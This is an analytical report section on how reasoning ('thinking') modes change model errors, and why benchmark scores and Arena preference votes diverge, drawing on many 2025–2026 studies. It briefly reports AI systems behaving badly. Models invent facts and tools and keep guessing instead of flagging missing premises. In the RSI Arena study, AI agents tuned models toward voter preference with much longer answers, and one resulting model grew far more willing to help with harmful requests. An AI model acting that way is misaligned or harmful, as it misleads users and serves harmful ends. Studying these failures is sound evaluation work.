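*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts all four outcomes for Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

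| Model size | Both right | Only thinking right | Only direct right | Both wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.32% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 62.98% | +6.94 |
| 4B | 33.96% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 48.06% | +6.32 |
| 8B | 44.68% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 36.08% | +4.24 |
| 14B | 52.36% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 30.43% | +3.70 |
| 32B | 54.92% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 28.60% | +3.95 |

Thinking helped at every size, but less in the larger models. In the 8B model, it made nearly two correct answers wrong for every three wrong answers it fixed. The net gain was 4 points, but the two modes' results differed on 19% of the questions. Some of that difference is probably due to chance.

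Reasoning can derive a number from the information in a mathematics problem, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It can also lead a model away from a fact it can recall. Wang and colleagues found that when a model answered correctly in direct mode but wrongly after thinking, its reasoning often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "but I'm getting confused". To reduce these errors, they trained two models by comparing attempts with thinking against direct answers to the same question, and lowering the reward for thinking when the direct answers were better. This improved factual reliability in both models without reducing their performance in mathematics.

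Questions about things that don't exist are a harder test, because the only good response is to say that they don't exist. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models invented answers more often than other models. But more reasoning did not make this worse, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Perhaps training taught these models to answer whenever possible, in which case thinking for less time wouldn't help.

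### Invented tools

Agents can also invent tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on tasks for which it had no suitable tool. When given only irrelevant tools, the model hallucinated in 36.2% of cases without thinking and 56.8% with it. When given no tools, it did so in 4.1% of cases without thinking and 5.4% with it. The paper reports higher rates with thinking for every pair it tested and concludes that the problem is widespread.

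Arena's agent data contradict this for a much stronger model. Arena reported that Claude Opus 4.8 without thinking had one of the highest rates of tool hallucination on its agent board. The two tests measure somewhat different failures. Arena also counts a call as hallucinated when faulty syntax garbles the tool's name, which a model could prevent by checking the call. *The Reasoning Trap* tests whether a model can refrain from using a tool when none fits. Thinking could plausibly reduce garbled names while making models more likely to call a tool when none fits. Training probably matters too, since Opus 4.8 is newer and developers now train models heavily for agent work.

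### Long reasoning about easy or unanswerable questions

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models easy counting questions whose answer was always two. A typical question was how many fruits there are, given an apple and an orange. The researchers inserted one to five distractions between the description of the items and the question, either irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code.

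With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. The simple answer often appeared in its reasoning, which then returned to the distractions as if every detail in the prompt had to be used. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with the code it rose as the model reasoned more.

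DeepSeek-R1 had the largest fall, from 70% to 30% with five distractions. This figure needs more caution because the researchers did not control how long R1 reasoned. They took five attempts at each question and compared the shortest with the longest. Models tend to write more when a question confuses them, so the longest attempts may be wrong because of that confusion and not because the model reasoned for too long.

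Opus 4 solved more logic puzzles when the researchers asked it to reason for longer, but when it chose the length itself, its longest attempts did worse. The fruit questions are better evidence against long reasoning, because Opus 4 got worse on them even when the researchers set the length.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such errors. Gema and colleagues found no similar decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Real prompts may be more like the distracting ones, since people paste in whole emails and documents when only one line matters.

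Thinking can also make models worse at handling questions that lack necessary information. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions with a necessary fact removed. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as they did for complete questions. They often noticed early that something was missing, but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant instead of committing to that conclusion. Non-reasoning models gave shorter answers and were quicker to point out what was missing.

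These were different models rather than matched modes of the same model, so differences in training may explain the result. Reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer does little to train a model to stop and report that a problem has none. Long reasoning can also exceed the token limit, as GPT-OSS-20B's often did on PhantomBench at medium and high effort.

### Which errors benchmarks and voters catch

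The table shows how thinking affects each type of error and who would catch that error. The last column is a judgement based on what a voter can see when comparing two answers.

| Error | Effect of thinking | Would a benchmark count it? | Would an ordinary voter notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation or lost step | Fewer | Yes, if it changes the final answer | Only by checking the result or running the code |
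| Unchecked first guess | Fewer | Yes, if the question has an answer key | Sometimes, if the other answer explains the mistake |
| Wrong count or missing part | Fewer | IFEval would, but AIME and GPQA wouldn't | A missing section, yes; a wrong word count, rarely |
| Broken rule about exact form | More | IFEval would, but AIME and GPQA wouldn't | Unwanted extra text, usually; a stray comma, rarely |
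| Invented fact | Fewer or more, depending on the model | SimpleQA and PersonQA would | Rarely, unless they know the subject |
| Invented tool | Fewer or more, depending on the model | Only a test of tool use | Only in agent work, if the task fails |
| Wrong answer to an easy question with distractions | More in some models | Rarely, because standard tests leave out the distractions | Almost always |
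| Failure to point out missing information | More, in comparisons of different models | Rarely, because most test questions have an answer | Usually, if the other answer points it out |
| Trust in impossible statistics | No clear change | Rarely | Rarely, and both versions make the mistake |

Reasoning benchmarks are good at detecting the errors that thinking removes most reliably. AIME consists entirely of problems in which one mistake makes the answer wrong. Its problems don't specify a tone, leave out necessary facts or include irrelevant emails. By contrast, few voters will rework a calculation, but they know what they asked for and can see when an answer ignores it.

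A thinking version can therefore make fewer errors overall without winning more votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking corrects 40 of every 1,000 answers and adds errors to 15 that were right. Accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points if the answer key covered all of these errors. But if voters noticed a quarter of the corrections and two thirds of the new errors, each version would gain 10 votes and they would tie.

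The balance between errors removed and errors added depends on the model. Thinking improved instruction following in most of the Hunyuan models, and GPT-5's thinking model made fewer serious factual errors than its non-thinking one. In such cases, thinking adds few visible mistakes to offset the ones it removes, so its advantage is more likely to show in the votes. With thinking, Qwen3 follows instructions slightly less well and regularly gets facts wrong that it would otherwise get right. Both problems reduce that advantage, but neither seems large enough to explain Thinking-2507's 22-point deficit on Arena.

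## What the gap says about benchmarks and votes as measures

A model can also win votes without making fewer errors. In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta earned that rating with an unreleased "experimental chat version", a detail Willison at first missed in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. When Arena tested the version people could download, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

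Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to update its own policies. The published answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. These differences in style don't suggest better reasoning.

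Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Style control's original features don't cover emoji or a chatty tone, so it probably missed much of what Meta had changed. The drop to 32nd may be smaller in rating points than it sounds, because many models had nearly equal scores.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team used different models for different benchmarks. A reader comparing Maverick's rating with its benchmark scores could therefore have been comparing two models.

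### Three readings of the gap

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is taken to measure, so its validity depends on the claim being made about it as well as on the test itself. AIME is a good measure of competition mathematics but a doubtful measure of general usefulness. A vote is good evidence of which answer someone liked, but weaker evidence of which answer was correct.

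If benchmarks overstate general usefulness, we should expect a small gap in votes. The journalist Benj Edwards took roughly this view in July 2024, in a passage that Willison quoted. He wrote that benchmarks fail to convey the experience of using a model, and that arena votes are a better way to judge one. The best argument for this view is that few people bring competition problems to a chatbot. The evidence against it would be benefits that people get on ordinary prompts but don't notice when they vote. For example, OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show that the thinking model made far fewer serious factual errors than the direct one on typical ChatGPT prompts.

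Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, blames the votes instead. It argues that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large.

The example is striking, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret because some of those votes must have been matters of taste, on which careful readers also disagree. Surge was also a vendor auditing a rival way of judging models, not running a controlled study. Evidence that voters usually pick the more accurate answer would count against Surge's view.

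Arena holds that preference and accuracy are different qualities, and that neither is enough alone. In 2026, it checked more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 text battles. Models with higher preference ratings were only slightly more factual, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal". Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Arena has an interest in votes remaining a respected measure, since its paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year at the current rate (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). But that interest would give it little reason to publicise how weakly votes track factual accuracy.

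A vote for a less accurate answer is compatible with either of the last two views. If the voter would have changed the vote after learning of the error, the vote failed by the voter's own standard; otherwise, the voter wanted something other than accuracy. Arena could test this by showing new voters some of the battles it has already checked, with the false claims marked, and counting how many vote differently from the original voters.

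### What benchmark scores leave out

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether benchmarks predict votes. Ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. The researchers then scored the ten models on 20 benchmarks and collected blind votes from conference visitors and people online. Because the models shared a base, they resemble a large set of same-base pairs.

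Benchmark progress and human ratings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. WildBench, a set of chat prompts graded by an LLM judge, correlated most closely with the ratings, at 0.95. Competition mathematics scores did not correspond to the ratings, and the model with the highest AIME 2026 score ranked eighth of ten. That model's exact rank is uncertain because the ratings rest on only 795 votes. Still, thinking raises benchmark scores most in mathematics, which was among the weakest predictors of human ratings in this study.

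Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's own instruct model in the style-controlled ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Benchmark progress barely changed, and the changes in the two measures were unrelated. The largest gain was 172 points, for a model whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of that gain was probably deserved, because a 61-token answer often leaves out something useful.

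Checkable answers bring a different problem because the checking program has to find the answer in the reply. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice replies in the form "The best answer is A" soon after the Llama 4 launch. That change alone raised Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, from 36 to 43 on the Intelligence Index, while Maverick gained only one point. In *RSI Arena*, one model lost 18 points of benchmark progress in the second round, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the expected format, though a person reading them might not have noticed any decline.

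Thinking variants are also trained on the kind of problem that reasoning benchmarks contain. This training is legitimate and builds real skill, but the skill may not carry over equally well to other work. Qwen's Thinking-2507 led its instruct counterpart by 22 percentage points on AIME but by only 3.6 on GPQA, so the gain varies widely even among exam questions. Requests for help with a contract or a difficult email are even less like the training problems.

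Benchmark scores near 100% are less useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on AIME 2025, but a model that solves 90% of such problems on average would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score whether a model is very good or nearly perfect. A better model also can't score higher than 100%, so the gap between the thinking and instruct versions of a model may close because the test has become too easy, not because thinking has stopped helping.

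### Can voters detect errors?

Researchers can test voters directly by making pairs of answers where one is known to be more accurate. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with long factual answers, where the false facts were often not obvious. Three people judged each pair. On average, they called 18% of pairs a tie and chose the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest.

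Out of 100 such pairs, a typical judge would pick the better answer 63 times and the worse one 19 times, with 18 ties. Counting ties as half wins gives a win rate of 72%, or a lead of about 160 rating points. These judges were far from reliable, but they did much better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with Surge's claim that voters only reward appearance.

Arena's voters probably do worse. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, the answer with the higher accuracy score won only 58% of the time. Some of the difference comes from grading errors, and some from battles between answers that were almost equally accurate. But answers from two unrelated models also differ in length, tone and format, so accuracy is only one of the things that can affect a vote.

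Giving people the source material may help less than expected. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people saw the relevant context while comparing pairs of final answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they agreed with an LLM judge's correctness score 41 times, or 72% (interval 59% to 82%). The LLM judge may have been wrong in some of the remaining cases, so not every disagreement is necessarily a human error.

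People also misjudge when to doubt a chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who thought a question would be hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, even when it was correct. This could lower thinking variants' ratings on the difficult questions where they have the largest advantage, although the study didn't compare two models.

Arena's fact-check data suggest that answers contain many errors that voters could miss. Models made about five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one error, but errors probably cluster in fewer answers. The fact-check covers only claims that a web search can settle, so it leaves out most errors in calculation and logic, which are the ones that thinking removes most reliably.

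Arena now offers a ranking that blends the two measures, with factuality counting for 25% by default. An answer that makes no claims isn't penalised for accuracy, but it will usually lose votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that this ranking, unlike style control, checks answers for errors directly. Publishing factuality scores for the thinking and instruct versions of the same model side by side would show whether there is a difference in accuracy that the votes don't reflect.

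### Careless votes

Careless voting cannot explain every result. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings can change when only 10% of votes are of poor quality, whether from apathetic visitors or from people trying to promote a model. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a thinking variant would win 60% of its battles when everyone voted carefully, and half the voters clicked at random, it would still win 55%.

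Random clicking can shrink a model's lead but can't reverse it, so it can't explain the 22-point lead of Qwen's Instruct-2507 over the thinking version. Some voters must have consistently preferred the instruct version's answers, whether or not they had good reasons.

### Private testing on Arena

Ratings can also mislead because of how developers choose the models they enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about 2 million battles and found that a few companies had tested many private variants on Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

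Picking the highest of many noisy scores produces a rating that is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. If each variant receives 3,000 votes, its rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average. Arena's *Our response* gives a similar figure of about 11 points and adds that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It dismisses a much larger estimate of over 100 points as the product of an arbitrary simulation setting.

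An 11-point error would be larger than the average lead of Claude's thinking versions, which is only about 7 points. For models with tens of thousands of votes, though, a few lucky early votes would have little effect on the score. Arena also promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

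This reply addresses only luck. When variants really differ, choosing the one voters like best raises the rating permanently. Arena considers that a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but this assumes that voters' preferences identify the best model, which is the point in dispute. A developer that tried 20 versions of its chat model and two of its thinking model would also give the chat model an advantage unrelated to thinking. This problem affects same-weights pairs less than sibling pairs such as OpenAI's, because most tuning affects both modes.

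Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which they could use for training. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. The objection is fair, but Maverick shows that tuning for preference can also raise ratings from human voters.

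### Two biases that Arena corrected in May 2026

When Arena began to count battles converted from ordinary chats, it found two biases in the new votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating model, as it does to correct for style.

Neither bias should affect the gap between two versions of the same model much. If Arena assigns sides at random, each version appears on the left about equally often. Both versions also come from the same company, so they share any advantage from the earlier conversation. But the correction treats both versions alike, so it can't remove an extra advantage that one of them might get from continuing a conversation in its own style. The version that more people choose for ordinary chats would get that advantage more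 often.

### Luce's axiom and near-identical models

Bradley-Terry ratings rest on Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. For votes between pairs, this implies that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A should beat C at 3 to 1. This lets Arena compare two models that have rarely been paired.

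The economist Gérard Debreu described in 1960 how the axiom can fail. Suppose a listener chooses between two recordings of the same symphony that differ only in that one is slightly better played. The listener will usually choose the better one. A choice between either recording and a different piece depends mostly on taste, so the small difference in playing hardly matters. Results against the other piece would therefore make the two recordings look more evenly matched than they are.

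Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern on Arena. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. To describe the effect, the researchers multiplied the gap between related models by a factor k. On Arena's scale, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−k(A − B)/400))

k is 1 for unrelated models and was 1.37 for versions of one model, possibly because related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so much of the random variation in their appeal cancels out when they are compared with each other. If that variation has a correlation of ρ between two related models and none between unrelated ones, k is 1/√(1 − ρ). A k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

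The multiplier makes a lead larger but can't change which model is ahead, and at the small gaps between twins it barely changes the win rate. Correcting the main set of votes moved no model by more than 8 points and didn't swap the order of any two siblings. The axiom does fail, but by far too little to explain why a large benchmark gain changes ratings so little.

Nobody has established the right value of k for thinking and instruct versions of the same model. The main test included no such pairs, and long reasoning may make the two versions' wording less alike. If it does, k would be closer to 1, since similar wording went with more decisive votes.

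Direct battles between twins avoid this uncertainty. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a pair's win rate to within about 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were. Smaller gaps take far more votes to detect. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 53% win rate from an even split would require about 2,200 decisive votes, and a 51% win rate, typical of the Claude pairs, would require nearly 20,000.

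Direct battles between the two versions would also show how often voters call a tie. Two versions can have close ratings because their answers are almost the same or because some users prefer one and some prefer the other, but ties would be far more common in the first case. A developer could offer only the cheaper version if the answers are almost the same, but should let people choose if their preferences differ.

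### Which measure for which decision

A company choosing the default model for a chat app wants to know what its users will like, so blind votes from those users, with no correction for delay, are the best starting point. But votes alone would have favoured Maverick's experimental version, so the company should fact-check a sample of answers before it decides. If two versions are within about 10 rating points of each other, cost and speed are probably better reasons to choose between them.

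For hard technical work, a correct answer matters more than a pleasant one, so reasoning benchmarks are a better guide than preference votes. A programmer will learn more from a coding benchmark than from AIME. Testing both modes on past problems from the same job, with known answers, is better still. Fifty problems can be enough if the difference is large. If thinking fixes ten answers and spoils two, McNemar's statistic is 5.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For long tasks with tools, results from agent sessions are more relevant than exam scores or chat votes.

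Developers and governments that track capability for safety purposes need to know the most a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network. An attacker would use maximum reasoning effort, so tests should use it too, along with tools and a generous token budget. Testing only the instruct version could badly understate the risk. Preference ratings are a poor warning signal, since Claude Fable 5.2's large lead in agent work did not show in its text votes. Easy benchmarks are also a poor signal once every strong model scores at the top of the scale.

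Capability scores also don't measure whether a model will refuse a harmful request. In *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues reported that the model that lost 18 points of benchmark progress also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, which tests this willingness, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Anyone who followed only its benchmark progress would have thought it was becoming less dangerous.
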